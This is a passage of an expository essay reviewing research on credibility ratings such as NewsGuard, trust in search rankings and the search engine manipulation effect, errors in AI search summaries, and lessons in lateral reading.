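Much of this success came from people distrusting sites they had never heard of. When the researchers left out ratings from people who didn't know a source, the crowd became much worse at telling good sources from bad ones. Distrusting unfamiliar names works well against obscure junk, but it would also penalise a careful new local paper. Rand told MIT News that the method looked promising for removing really bad content, which is easier than ranking respectable outlets.

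### Labels in people's browsers

The best test of whether ratings change what people read and believe is a field experiment by Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*. They surveyed 3,862 American adults between 28 May and 9 June 2020 and offered a randomly chosen group an incentive to install NewsGuard's browser extension. The extension placed a shield beside links in search results and social media feeds, green for sites that scored 60 or more and red for those that scored less. In late June, 3,337 participants answered a second survey. The researchers also had browsing records from 968 participants.

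Participants had the labels for three to four weeks. On 1 July NewsGuard began charging for the extension, and the shields stopped showing ratings to anyone who hadn't paid. The researchers followed people's browsing until 13 July to see whether any effect lasted.

The labels had no detectable effect on the quality of the news that people read, either while the labels were working or afterwards. People with the extension didn't make measurably fewer visits to unreliable sites or more visits to reliable ones, and the average score of the sites they visited didn't measurably rise.

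The labels didn't change beliefs either. In the second survey, participants judged ten widely circulated statements about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, six of them false. The estimated effects on belief in the true and the false statements were all below 0.03 standard deviations. Trust in the media didn't change measurably. The labels therefore didn't improve discernment or cause blanket scepticism.

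The study could detect changes of about 0.07 standard deviations in attitudes and 0.09 in browsing, so a small sample doesn't explain these results. The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of the treatment group that installed the extension, 95 percent in one passage and about 57 percent in another. If the lower figure is right, the smallest detectable effects on actual users would be about 0.11 and 0.16, which are still small. Aslett told Nieman Lab that the researchers had expected the labels to help.

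The labels may have helped the tenth of participants whose news had the lowest average scores beforehand. The average score of the news they read rose by an estimated 5.4 percent while the labels were working and 8.6 percent in the two weeks afterward. The researchers suggest that the effect grew after the labels had gone because people gradually learned which sites were poor. That could be right, but the result could also be chance, because the group had only about 97 people, including those without the extension, and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison. An experiment with many more such readers could settle it.

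### Why an accurate label can change so little

Most participants had little room to improve. More than 65 percent hadn't visited any unreliable sites in the two to three weeks before the experiment, and participants' news already scored an average of 87.6 out of 100. If the worst-off tenth improved by 5.4 percent and nobody else changed, the average for the whole sample would rise by only about half a percent.

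People may also have seen few labels. The median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages, and the researchers couldn't record which shields appeared. Aslett and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which an expert rating beside a mock article did affect how true people thought its claim was. Those participants saw the rating and the article together, which is rarer in ordinary browsing.

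Even when people notice a label, it may only confirm what they already think. Pennycook and Rand's participants could mostly tell mainstream outlets from fake ones by name. This may also partly explain why publishers' logos made no difference in the experiment by Dias and colleagues.

In Aslett and colleagues' experiment, the readers who got the poorest news were the ones whose choice of news seemed to improve. This doesn't support another common explanation, that devoted readers of poor sites ignore the labels. Some probably do, since people who think journalists are corrupt have little reason to believe a rating by journalists.

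A reader who avoided every red site would still come across false claims, because each score describes a whole site. Suppose she reads 960 claims on green sites, where 5 percent (48) are false, and 40 on red sites, where half (20) are false. Avoiding the red sites would spare her fewer than a third of the false claims, though perhaps the worst ones, and she would also miss 20 true claims. Many false claims don't reach people through news sites. The survey participants could have heard the statements from friends, politicians or television, where they would have seen no shield.

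### Are the raters biased?

NewsGuard's most persistent critic is Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low score, which accuses it of marking down conservative media. NewsGuard replies that it applies the same apolitical criteria to everyone. It points out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, and the conservative *Daily Caller* higher than the liberal *Daily Kos*. It adds that one advocacy group accused it of bias against conservatives and another accused it of favouring them within a few months. This isn't strong evidence of fairness, because NewsGuard chose the examples and even a biased rater can have critics on both sides.

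Comparing the average scores of conservative and liberal sites wouldn't settle the question either, because lower scores for conservative sites could mean that the raters are unfair or that the sites are less careful. Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, announced a study that found no bias against conservative outlets. One of its researchers said that small, strongly partisan sites tend to lack the editorial practices and transparency that NewsGuard rewards. This is plausible, but critics could still object to how many points NewsGuard gives for such practices.

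Different raters mostly agree. Aslett and colleagues report that NewsGuard rated 88 percent of the sites on one list of fake-news publishers as unreliable, and 99 percent of those on a list of mainstream sites as reliable. Lin and colleagues, also cited in the Hub's announcement, compared six sets of expert ratings in 2023 and found them generally highly correlated. This agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are accurate, because the experts may all overlook the same problems.

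The crowd ratings are a more independent check, because Pennycook and Rand weighted Republicans and Democrats equally and still got results close to the fact-checkers'. Political bias is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap between mainstream and fake sites in expert ratings. It could still affect borderline cases, where an analyst's judgment of what counts as "egregiously misleading" can decide 22 points of a site's score.

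### The legal fight over advertising

Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low rating, sued NewsGuard for defamation in 2023. A federal court dismissed the case in March 2025, holding that the ratings were protected opinion. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) posed a more serious threat to the company. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media.

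In May 2025 the FTC demanded extensive records from NewsGuard about its ratings, customers and finances since its founding. That September it let Omnicom and Interpublic, two of the largest advertising companies, merge on conditions that effectively barred the new company from using NewsGuard's ratings. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for its journalism. In March the FTC's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* replied that the agency was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had illegally agreed to withhold advertising, and that NewsGuard was one of 17 recipients of such demands.

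In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding since 2018 on common standards for where advertisements could appear. The agencies accepted court orders barring such agreements. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the FTC then dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records. A judge refused to block the Omnicom condition while the lawsuit continued because, according to NewsGuard's lawyer, she thought the company hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeals judges also asked what harm it had suffered. The FTC later obtained a similar order against Havas, the last of the six biggest agencies.

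Neither side's legal argument depends on whether the ratings are accurate. Competing agencies could break antitrust law by agreeing to boycott sites even if their list contained no errors. NewsGuard argues that the Constitution would protect its ratings even if they were biased.

The orders could still weaken the ratings' influence on publishers. Under the April settlement, the three agencies can't use judgments of a site's accuracy or journalistic standards to direct advertising unless the advertiser explicitly asks them to. Labels seem to change most readers' habits very little, so publishers with low scores may have worried more about losing advertisers than about losing readers. But NewsGuard told the FTC that it had less than 0.1 percent of the market for tools that help advertisers avoid unsuitable sites, so the financial threat may never have been large.

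## Search engines: trust in the order of results

NewsGuard had to persuade people to install its shields, but everyone who uses a search engine sees a judgement about websites, because the engine lists some above others. The engine doesn't show users the reasons for that order.

### How a page reaches the top

A search engine finds pages that match the words in a query and then puts them in order. Early engines relied heavily on those words to set the order, so a page could rank higher by repeating "cheap flights" a hundred times. In 1998 Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, described a measure called PageRank, which treats a link to a page as a vote for it.

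Search engines score pages partly by the links that point to them, and some links count for more than others. *How Does Ranking Affect User Choice in Online Search?* (Glick, Richards and colleagues, 2014) explains this kind of score as the probability that someone who starts on a random page and keeps clicking random links will end up on a given page. Suppose the web has three pages. A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. In the long run, the clicker spends 40 percent of her time on A, 40 percent on C and 20 percent on B. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores twice as high because the clicker always goes from C to A, but goes from A to B only half the time. In Google's version, she also jumps to a random page now and then. Search engines combine such scores with an analysis of each page's text and records of what earlier users clicked.

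People tend to link to pages they find useful, so an order based partly on links puts many good pages near the top. Users who keep finding what they want there learn to start there, and they come to treat a high position as a sign of credibility. A student told The Cornell Daily Sun (2007) that information "starts getting less accurate" further down the list. But links and clicks measure popularity, and matching words measure relevance, so a page that repeats a popular myth can still rank high.

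In *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008) warn that a page at the top of the results attracts more clicks and links, which help to keep it there.

A high position in search results is worth money, so a trade called search engine optimisation has grown up to help websites get one. Some of its methods are harmless, such as giving a page a clearer title. Others fake the links that search engines count as votes for a page. In February 2011 *The New York Times* reported that the department store J.C. Penney had been coming first on Google for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding", with the help of thousands of paid links on hundreds of other websites, many of them unrelated to clothes or furnishings. Shoppers who took the top position as a sign of popularity could not see that paid links had helped the store reach it. J.C. Penney denied knowing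 about the links, and Google pushed it far down the results.

### Reversing Google's results

Researchers have secretly changed the order of results to find out how much users depend on it. In the best-known experiment, Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (*In Google we trust*, 2007) tracked Cornell students' eyes as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where New York's tallest mountain is. One group saw Google's normal results, a second saw the first two results swapped, and a third saw each page of ten in reverse order.

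The students with reversed results sensed that something was wrong. They spent an average of 10.9 seconds looking over the results, compared with 6.5 seconds for students who saw the normal order, according to The Cornell Daily Sun. But they still succeeded less often, and when asked afterwards, none of them had suspected tampering.

*Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. Separate judges, who did not know Google's order, assessed which results looked most promising. The most telling cases are those where a student in the normal or swapped group clicked on just one of the top two results. When the judges preferred the first result, students chose it 34 times out of 36. When the judges preferred the second, students still chose the first 15 times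 out of 24. So relevance affected their choices, but often not enough to outweigh position. The sample was small, with 22 students divided among the three groups and usable eye data from only 16.

Keane and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 30 science students in Dublin, who answered 16 questions about computing on an imitation of Google. In the normal order, 70 percent of first clicks went to Google's top result. When that result was at the bottom, it received only 10 percent, while the result Google had ranked tenth, now at the top, received 41 percent.

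Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the Cornell experiment in Germany in 2016 with 25 students. As in the original, students looked longer when the results were reversed, for 37.6 seconds instead of 16.5. But this time about half the clicks in the reversed group went to the bottom result, which Google had ranked first. In the statistical analysis, position had more effect than relevance on where students looked, but relevance had much more effect on what they clicked.

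The experiment is weak evidence for the decline in trust in Google that the paper's title suggests. Most participants were studying library and information management or a similar subject, and their courses may have covered web searching. They couldn't write their own queries, and they rated the results after finishing each task. Schultheiß and colleagues consider these ratings an improvement on using outside judges, but a student who has just found the answer on a page already knows that the page is relevant. That could make relevance seem to influence clicks more than it did.

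Guan and Cutrell, in *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, moved only the best result. Their 18 participants used Microsoft's search engine for 12 tasks, and the researchers placed the right result in the first, second, fourth, fifth, seventh or eighth position. Half the tasks asked for a particular website and half for a piece of information. The table shows what happened on the information tasks:

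| Position of the best result | Looked at it | Clicked on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 89% |
| 2 | 94% | 33% |
| 4 | 89% | 17% |
| 5 | 44% | 17% |
| 7 | 39% | 6% |
| 8 | 22% | 0% |

People missed results near the bottom largely because they never looked at them, but when the best result was in fourth place, 89 percent saw it and only 17 percent clicked on it. Guan and Cutrell suggest that people trusted the engine's order over their own impression. Participants looking for a particular website did better, clicking on the right result 39 percent of the time when it was in fourth place. It is easier to recognise a company's homepage from a short description than to tell which of ten pages contains a fact. Position seems to matter most when people have little other information to judge by.

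People also favored higher-placed results in ordinary searches. Glick and colleagues studied searches on Microsoft's Bing from late 2010 and early 2011, when the order of some results changed for reasons that seemed unrelated to their quality. For "phone numbers", two directory sites kept switching between first and second place, and whichever was first got more clicks. One site got clicks on 29.5 percent of the occasions when it was first and 16.8 percent when it was second. The other got 27.4 and 15.4 percent. Across four queries, dropping from first to second place cut the odds of a click by between one third and two thirds. Microsoft, Google's main competitor, helped fund the research while regulators were investigating the power of search engines, but the figures fit the laboratory results.

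### Is it a mistake to trust the order?

The experiments reversed an order that was normally good, so they don't show that it is foolish to rely on that order. When Keane and colleagues asked 14 other students to rank the results, presented in random order, the students' average ranking agreed closely with Google's. Someone who usually clicks on the first result will therefore do fairly well with little effort. If that result turns out to be useless, going back to try another takes only a few seconds.

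People who click the top result may do so without trusting Google at all. Keane and colleagues think many people read down the list and stop at the first result that seems good enough, a strategy called satisficing. One of their earlier experiments found the same preference for top results in plain text lists that didn't name a search engine. But the name probably matters too. Jansen, Zhang and Schultz showed people identical results under four search engine brands, and the average relevance ratings for the highest-rated and lowest-rated brands differed by 25 percent.

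Either habit works well for finding New York's tallest mountain, because the searcher can usually tell when she has found the answer. Either is riskier when a misleading page can look helpful. Kammerer and Gerjets (2014), in *The Role of Search Result Position and Source Trustworthiness*, asked 40 German students without medical training to research two treatments for Bechterew's disease, a rheumatic disease of the spine. Some saw the most trustworthy sources at the top of the list and others at the bottom. The second group opened fewer of the trustworthy sources and used less of their information in their written arguments.

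In a second experiment, Kammerer and Gerjets presented the same results in a grid, where it was less obvious which came first. Students then mostly chose the trustworthy sources, wherever these appeared in the grid. So they could recognise a better source from its description, but a ranked list made them less likely to use that ability.

People's trust in the order of results therefore seems to match fairly well how often the top results are useful. But they adjust that trust too little when the ranking gets worse, and there's little sign that they distinguish between whether a result is relevant and whether it is true.

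### Could a biased ranking swing an election?

In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson reported that biased search results could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 percent or more, and by up to 80 percent in some groups. They called this the search engine manipulation effect.

In three studies, participants read a short introduction to the candidates in an election and said whom they would vote for. They then used a mock search engine and answered again. Everyone could reach the same 30 or so web pages, but some saw pages favouring one candidate first, while others saw an order that favoured a rival or, in some experiments, neither candidate. In two of the studies, Americans considered an Australian election they knew little about. The third involved 2,150 voters in India during the 2014 national election.

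Zweig shows in *Watching the watchers* that the headline figures depend on an unusual measure. In the first experiment, the order favouring candidate A raised her support from 8 to 22 people in a group of 34. The order favouring candidate B raised his only from 23 to 24. Epstein and Robertson added the two gains and divided the total, 15, by the 31 people who had initially supported the favoured candidates. They called the result, 48 percent, the "vote manipulation power" and later described it as the proportion of undecided voters a search engine could sway.

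That description is wrong. If 100 voters start out evenly divided and a biased ranking raises one candidate's support from 50 to 74, her support has grown by 48 percent, but only 24 voters have switched sides. (The figure does match her winning margin of 48 votes, because each switch adds a vote to one side and takes one from the other.) With three candidates, the figure is even harder to interpret, and Zweig constructs an example in which it exceeds 100 percent.

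The effect on people who knew nothing about the candidates was still large. In the bigger American study, the ranking that favoured A moved a net 25 percent of its group towards her, and the ranking that favoured B moved 13 percent of its group towards him. In the control group, a balanced ranking moved 6 percent towards A. Compared with the control group, each biased ranking shifted people by about 19 percentage points towards the candidate it favoured.

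The effect was much weaker among Indian voters, who knew their candidates. The favoured candidates gained 29 votes out of 709, 16 out of 688, and 32 out of 753, or about 2 to 4 percent of each group. The 20 percent figure leaves out people who had turned away from the favoured candidate, on the theory that a search engine could identify them and not show them the biased results. The 80 percent figure comes from one demographic subgroup, and anyone who examines enough small groups will find some with a big change by chance.

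In The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (2015), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung reported that all 60 comparisons they looked at went in the predicted direction, though they had expected the whole effect to be noise. They objected mainly to generalizing from the laboratory to real elections. Participants answered the same questions again immediately after searching, so they may have assumed they should report what they had just read. The bias was also extreme, since pages that strongly supported the other candidate didn't appear until the fourth or fifth page of results. In a real campaign, people also hear from friends, television and the candidates.

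Epstein has since replicated the effect several times. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reports a shift of 39.0 percent by the same measure, from three experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Warning people that the results were biased reduced the shift to about 22 percent, and a more detailed warning reduced it to about 14 percent. Only alternating the results between the candidates removed it.

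In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) tested topics other than elections and recruited only people without strong views on them. Among the 246 people who saw biased results about whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, the number who held the view favoured by the results rose from 124 to 155, or from 50 to 63 percent. Epstein and Li report this as a 25 percent increase, and they found increases of 30.9 percent on fracking and 17.8 percent on whether people are born gay. They also note that in an earlier experiment, the few people who noticed the bias shifted even further than the rest. Perhaps noticing bias doesn't protect people, or perhaps the most attentive readers were more likely both to notice it and to be persuaded.

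Biased rankings can probably influence people who have no opinion yet, at least for a few minutes. None of these experiments tested whether the influence lasts until polling day, or whether Google or anyone else has ranked results to favour a candidate. If someone did, ordinary users would have trouble finding out, because they see only their own results, which may differ from other people's and which nobody normally saves.

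### When an advertiser pays for the place

Advertisers can also openly buy a place near the top. In 2001 a consumer group complained to the FTC that several search engines were mixing paid results with the rest. FTC staff replied in June 2002 with a letter urging search companies to distinguish paid results clearly and conspicuously. They reasoned that users expect an engine to rank results by relevance, so hiding a payment could violate the existing American law against deceptive practices.

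In June 2013 the FTC wrote again, to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones for shopping, travel and local businesses. It said advertisements had become harder to tell from other results. Some companies were marking them with background shading so pale that many people couldn't see it. The FTC recommended more visible shading or a border, and a plainly worded label close to the advertisement. The letters were guidance and did not prescribe a single design. Later that year Google began to drop the shading and put a small yellow "Ad" label beside each advertisement instead.

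Many users don't notice such labels or don't understand them. In a Pew survey published in 2005, 62 percent of American searchers didn't know that engines showed both paid and unpaid results, and only about one in six said they could always tell which was which. In 2017 Dirk Lewandowski, one of the researchers who repeated the Cornell experiment, asked 1,000 people representative of German internet users to mark the advertisements and the ordinary results on pictures of Google pages. Only 1.3 percent marked everything correctly. That is a demanding standard, but people who couldn't tell the two apart also chose advertisements about twice as often as those who could.

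An advertisement's position in search results depends on what the advertiser is willing to pay as well as on relevance, so a user who misses the label trusts that position too much. The advertisement may still be the most useful result, especially for someone who wants to buy something.

### Searching for a false story

Schools, governments and technology companies often advise people to search online when they doubt a story. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in five experiments with Americans between 2019 and 2021. They chose popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, usually within two or three days of publication, and had professional fact-checkers rate them. Participants judged whether each article was true, with or without encouragement to search first.

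In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles. It usually made them more likely to believe true ones too. Subtracting one effect from the other gives the change in discernment, in percentage points:

| Experiment | Belief in false articles | Belief in true articles | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. New articles, judged before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
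| 3. The same articles, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. COVID-19 articles, judged before and after searching | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. New articles, with search results recorded | +10.7 | +15 | about +4 |

The effects on true articles in the second and fourth experiments were small enough to be due to chance. Discernment rose slightly when researchers compared people who searched with people who didn't, and fell when the same people judged an article before and after searching. Overall, searching mostly made people more willing to believe what they read.

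Whether searching helps people judge articles depends on how many of the articles they check are true. Suppose someone checks 100 articles, of which 80 are true. If the effects were the same as in the fifth experiment, searching would lead her to accept 12 more true articles and about two more false ones. If only 20 were true, she would accept three more true articles and between eight and nine more false ones. People who search only when a story seems suspicious are probably closer to the second case.

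In the second experiment, 17.6 percent of people who had correctly called an article false or misleading changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly called an article true changed their answer to false or misleading.

Aslett and colleagues think this happens because of data voids, subjects on which a search engine can find few reliable pages. Mainstream newspapers seldom report that something did not happen, and fact-checkers never check most false stories. Low-quality sites copy from one another, so someone who looks for a second opinion may find the same claim on several sites and mistake it for independent confirmation. Magnus described this failure of cross-checking, and search engines make it worse by ranking the copies at the top.

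The words people type can lead them to unreliable news sites. One article in the fifth experiment warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63 percent returned an unreliable news site among the top ten results, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered". Reliable sources rarely use the phrase, so including it filters them out. About 9 percent of all searches consisted of the article's exact headline or address, and 77 percent of those returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of other searches. Part of that gap arose because the searches returned the original article, but most of it remained when the researchers excluded that article.

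In the same experiment, people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites became more likely to believe false articles. People who saw only very reliable sites became neither more nor less likely to believe them. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't assign the results at random, and people who paste in headlines may be easier to fool for other reasons.

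The fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false, though the results were in the same direction when the researchers used only the clearer cases. Searching can also help. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched for more information, and their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had found the videos rather unconvincing before they searched, and reliable pages about the pandemic were plentiful. Yet the fourth experiment by Aslett and colleagues was also about COVID-19, so searching doesn't always help even when a subject is well covered.

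Searching for a headline is a crude way to check a story. People have a better chance of noticing that a site is unreliable if they read laterally, as fact-checkers do.

### One answer instead of ten links

AI summaries change what a result's position means, because the search engine now answers the question above the list of results. Short answer boxes had already begun this change. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein and others added such boxes to their mock search engine and found that people spent less time searching and clicked on fewer results. A biased box could also shift voting preferences.

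Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent when it had none. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits. The summaries probably didn't cause the whole difference, because Google shows them more often for questions, which a sentence or two can answer. But the estimated fall in Wikipedia's traffic, which comes from a comparison better suited to finding causes, also suggests that summaries keep some people from clicking.

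Not clicking matters because the summaries are sometimes wrong. In early 2026 *The New York Times* reported a test in which the start-up Oumi ran several thousand factual questions through Google. About 90 percent of the summaries were correct, up from around 85 percent a few months before, but more than half of the correct ones linked to pages that didn't fully support them. Google objected that the test contained errors and didn't resemble what people search for. The questions were meant to be hard for AI systems, so everyday accuracy may well be higher.

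If summaries are right nine times in ten, readers do better to believe them all unless they are more than nine times as likely to doubt a false summary as a true one. But a summary gives them little basis for doubt. In a list of results, a user can see that a hospital and a vitamin shop disagree. A summary may give one answer without showing the disagreement, and its tone is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Summaries usually include links, but an experiment by Li and Aral suggests that the mere presence of links may reassure people.

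The average also does not show which errors do harm. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that a Google summary had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. A cancer charity said that patients should do the opposite, and that following the advice could leave them too weak for treatment.

Data voids still exist. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a championship that did not exist. Within a day, Google's AI answers were repeating the claim. Someone reading an ordinary list of results could at least have noticed that the claim came from Germain's own site.

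## Teaching people to check sources

Anyone who checked who had published the hot-dog story would have realized it was false. In the late 1930s, when many adults feared propaganda from Europe and at home, American schools began teaching pupils to question what they read and heard. Those lessons focused more on a message's wording than on its source.

### Seven devices

In 1937 Clyde Miller, of Columbia University's Teachers College, founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis in New York with money from Edward Filene, a Boston department-store owner. That November the Institute published a list of seven propaganda devices. Propagandists attach a bad label to an opponent ("name calling") or a noble word to their own side ("glittering generality"). They borrow the prestige of something people revere, such as a flag or a church ("transfer"), or quote someone people admire ("testimonial").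 They pose as ordinary people ("plain folks"), pick only the facts that suit them ("card stacking"), and suggest that everyone else has already joined ("band wagon"). The Institute supplied study materials to schools. Its 1939 book, *The Fine Art of Propaganda*, analysed the speeches of Charles Coughlin, a priest with a huge radio audience, and marked each device he used with a small symbol in the text.

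Honest people use these devices too. A doctor who recommends a vaccine and adds that her own children have had it is using a testimonial. The Institute didn't measure whether false messages contain the devices more often than true ones. Card stacking is different because it misleads people by leaving out facts, but a reader can detect it only by learning those facts from another source.

Critics charged that the lessons would make pupils cynical about every appeal, including good ones, an early version of the worry about blanket scepticism. Nobody seems to have tested this charge properly. The lessons may have had too little effect to do much harm, since Wayland Osborn reported in 1939 that high-school students who had studied propaganda resisted it no better than students who hadn't. The Institute suspended its work in January 1942, weeks after the United States entered the war, explaining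 that in wartime people could easily misunderstand impartial analysis of all propaganda.

### Checklists for websites

When the web arrived, librarians drew up lists of questions for judging a page. The best known is the CRAAP test, which Sarah Blakeslee and other librarians at California State University, Chico, introduced in 2004. The letters stand for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Students ask questions such as when the page last changed, whether it names an author with credentials, and whether it gives references. They can answer most of these without leaving the page, so the site's owner supplies the answers.

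Don Fallis and Martin Frické, information scientists at the University of Arizona, had already tested much of this advice. In a 2002 study, they compared 100 web pages about treating a child's fever with medical guidelines. Pages that named an author or gave medical credentials were no more accurate than others, and pages with advertising were no less accurate. Only a few signs predicted accuracy, including a copyright notice and an address ending in ".org". In their 2003 study of factual reference questions, keeping a site up to date didn't predict accuracy either, but links from other websites did. A site's owner can't add those links just by editing the page, although they can be faked, as J.C. Penney's paid links show.

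A ".org" address may have been a useful cue for judging fever advice in 2002, but anyone who pays a fee can register one. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, describes the International Life Sciences Institute, which has a ".org" address and calls itself a non-profit devoted to science that improves health. Giant food corporations back it, and it has long served as a platform for fighting regulation. When teachers recommend a cue that costs almost nothing to display, they give dishonest sites a reason to display it.

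### What fact-checkers do differently

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) studied how skilled people judge websites. They recorded the screens of ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year students at Stanford University while the participants thought aloud about live websites.

In one task, participants compared two articles about bullying. One was from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The other was from the American College of Pediatricians, a group with an estimated 200 to 500 members that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Five historians didn't clearly choose either group, and 15 of the 25 students preferred the College.

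The College's page would have done well on a checklist. It had an official-looking logo, an abstract, a doctor's name and a list of references, and seven of the ten historians commented on the references. Students also liked its bullet points and lack of advertising. The fact-checkers left the page after an average of 32 seconds to find out who ran the site. Eight of the ten historians left it, after an average of 88 seconds.

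The fact-checkers were reading laterally, which means opening new tabs across the top of the browser instead of reading down the page. One fact-checker did this in a second task, with an article on minimumwage.com arguing that paying American workers Danish wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs.

She looked at the article for six seconds and clicked on the site's "About" page, which named a parent organisation, the Employment Policies Institute. She opened the institute's website in a new tab and found a bland description of it as a non-profit research group. She called the description "profoundly not helpful", and after little more than half a minute she gave up on it and searched for the institute's name on Google. She skipped the first four results and chose an entry on SourceWatch, a reference site about lobbying and public relations, which said that a PR firm had created the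 institute as one of several front groups.

She then checked SourceWatch. Its entry quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute and seen no evidence that it had an office. She followed the footnote to a National Public Radio story and searched the text for the institute's name instead of reading it all. She concluded that the site was pushing an agenda a little over two minutes after she began. The firm behind the site, Berman and Company, lobbies for restaurants and hotels.

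All ten fact-checkers traced the site to the firm or its owner, in an average of three minutes and 25 seconds. Six historians and ten students also traced it, but most of them took much longer. Some failed because they searched badly. One historian typed "minimum wage.com", with a space, and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating.

The fact-checkers avoided a mistake that Aslett and colleagues later observed, in which people search for a dubious story's own words and find copies of it. Searching for the publisher is more likely to turn up an independent source. But the searcher still has to know which independent sources to trust, and fact-checkers have built up that knowledge over years.

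The scoring also favoured fact-checkers somewhat, because full marks on the minimum-wage task required naming the PR firm, and tracing sponsors is a large part of their work. Knowing who paid for an article gives readers a reason to look for better evidence, but it doesn't settle whether higher wages raise food prices.

### Six lessons in Lincoln, Nebraska

The Stanford researchers turned these habits into lessons and first tried them on 441 students at a school on the West Coast. They learned mainly to teach fewer strategies more thoroughly, so they gave more of the time to lateral reading. They then ran a larger trial in the high schools of Lincoln, Nebraska (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021, *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*). Teachers gave six lessons of about an hour each over three months in a compulsory government course. The researchers compared 271 students who took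 the lessons with 228 who took the usual course.

In the third lesson, students learn that a source's appearance can mislead in either direction. The teacher shows them againstmalaria.com and judges it by its looks. Its ".com" address, plain design and prominent requests for money might seem suspicious. The students then leave the site and find that the Against Malaria Foundation is a respected charity, which the charity evaluator GiveWell rates as highly cost-effective. Next they look at a post by Joseph Mercola, who may seem credible as a physician with more than 280,000 followers, and find that the US Food and Drug Administration has warned him three times about illegal claims for his products.

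The researchers' abstract uses the labels "matched/control" for the design and "cluster-randomized" for the analysis, and both can be accurate. Sawchuk (2020) reports in *A 'Good News' Story* that each pair of schools had broadly similar students and that the researchers randomly assigned half of the six schools to the lessons. With only three pairs, the taught school would come out ahead in every pair one time in eight by chance, even if the lessons did nothing. The researchers' stronger statistical result depends on how they modelled the differences between students and classes.

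Students took a test with six tasks at the start of the semester and a parallel version at the end. Sawchuk reports that students who had the lessons gained about two and a half points out of 14, while the others gained just over half a point. The lessons therefore added about two points, or a seventh of the scale. Andrews reports that the taught students doubled their scores but still earned only half the possible points. The two accounts don't quite agree, because a score that doubles by rising two and a half points ends at five, which is closer to a third of 14 than to half.

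The researchers were testing their own curriculum, and Google's charitable arm paid for the study. Sawchuk also mentions preliminary evidence that Black students and students who didn't speak English at home improved less than their classmates.

Another limitation of the test, which matters for the argument over scepticism, is that students could have gained marks on most of it merely by becoming more suspicious. According to the supplement to the study by Wineburg and colleagues, four of the six tasks gave students something they ought to doubt, such as an article by an author with a conflict of interest or a photo from an anonymous account. In the other two, students had to choose the better of two sources. Suspicion alone probably wouldn't have earned full marks even on the first four, since students had to explain at least some of their answers.

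### College courses and the wider evidence

In *Lateral reading*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added four one-hour modules on checking sources to an online nutrition course at an American state university. The average score of the 87 students who completed the study rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. The modules used examples about food, but the test covered social and political issues, so students could apply the method to new subjects. The study had no comparison group, but the rest of a five-week nutrition course seems unlikely to have had this effect.

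One question had students judge whether a website was a trustworthy source on global warming, when fossil-fuel companies had funded the organisation behind it. Before the modules, only three of the 87 students consulted another site, although the instructions said they could. Afterwards 67 did, but only 36 of them correctly questioned the original site's credibility. The other 31 still judged it credible or rejected it for irrelevant reasons, so students can learn to consult other sites faster than they learn to interpret what they find there.

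*Measuring what matters* describes a similar change among one biology teacher's ninth-grade students after five lessons. The share who tried to read laterally rose from 7 to 61 percent. Students also had to choose between a Wikipedia entry with more than 200 linked citations and a personal page on a university website that carried a broadside from the National Rifle Association. The share who chose Wikipedia for the right reasons rose from 6 to 59 percent. This is some evidence that the students had not simply become sceptical of everything, since they had learned to trust a source that many of them had rejected.

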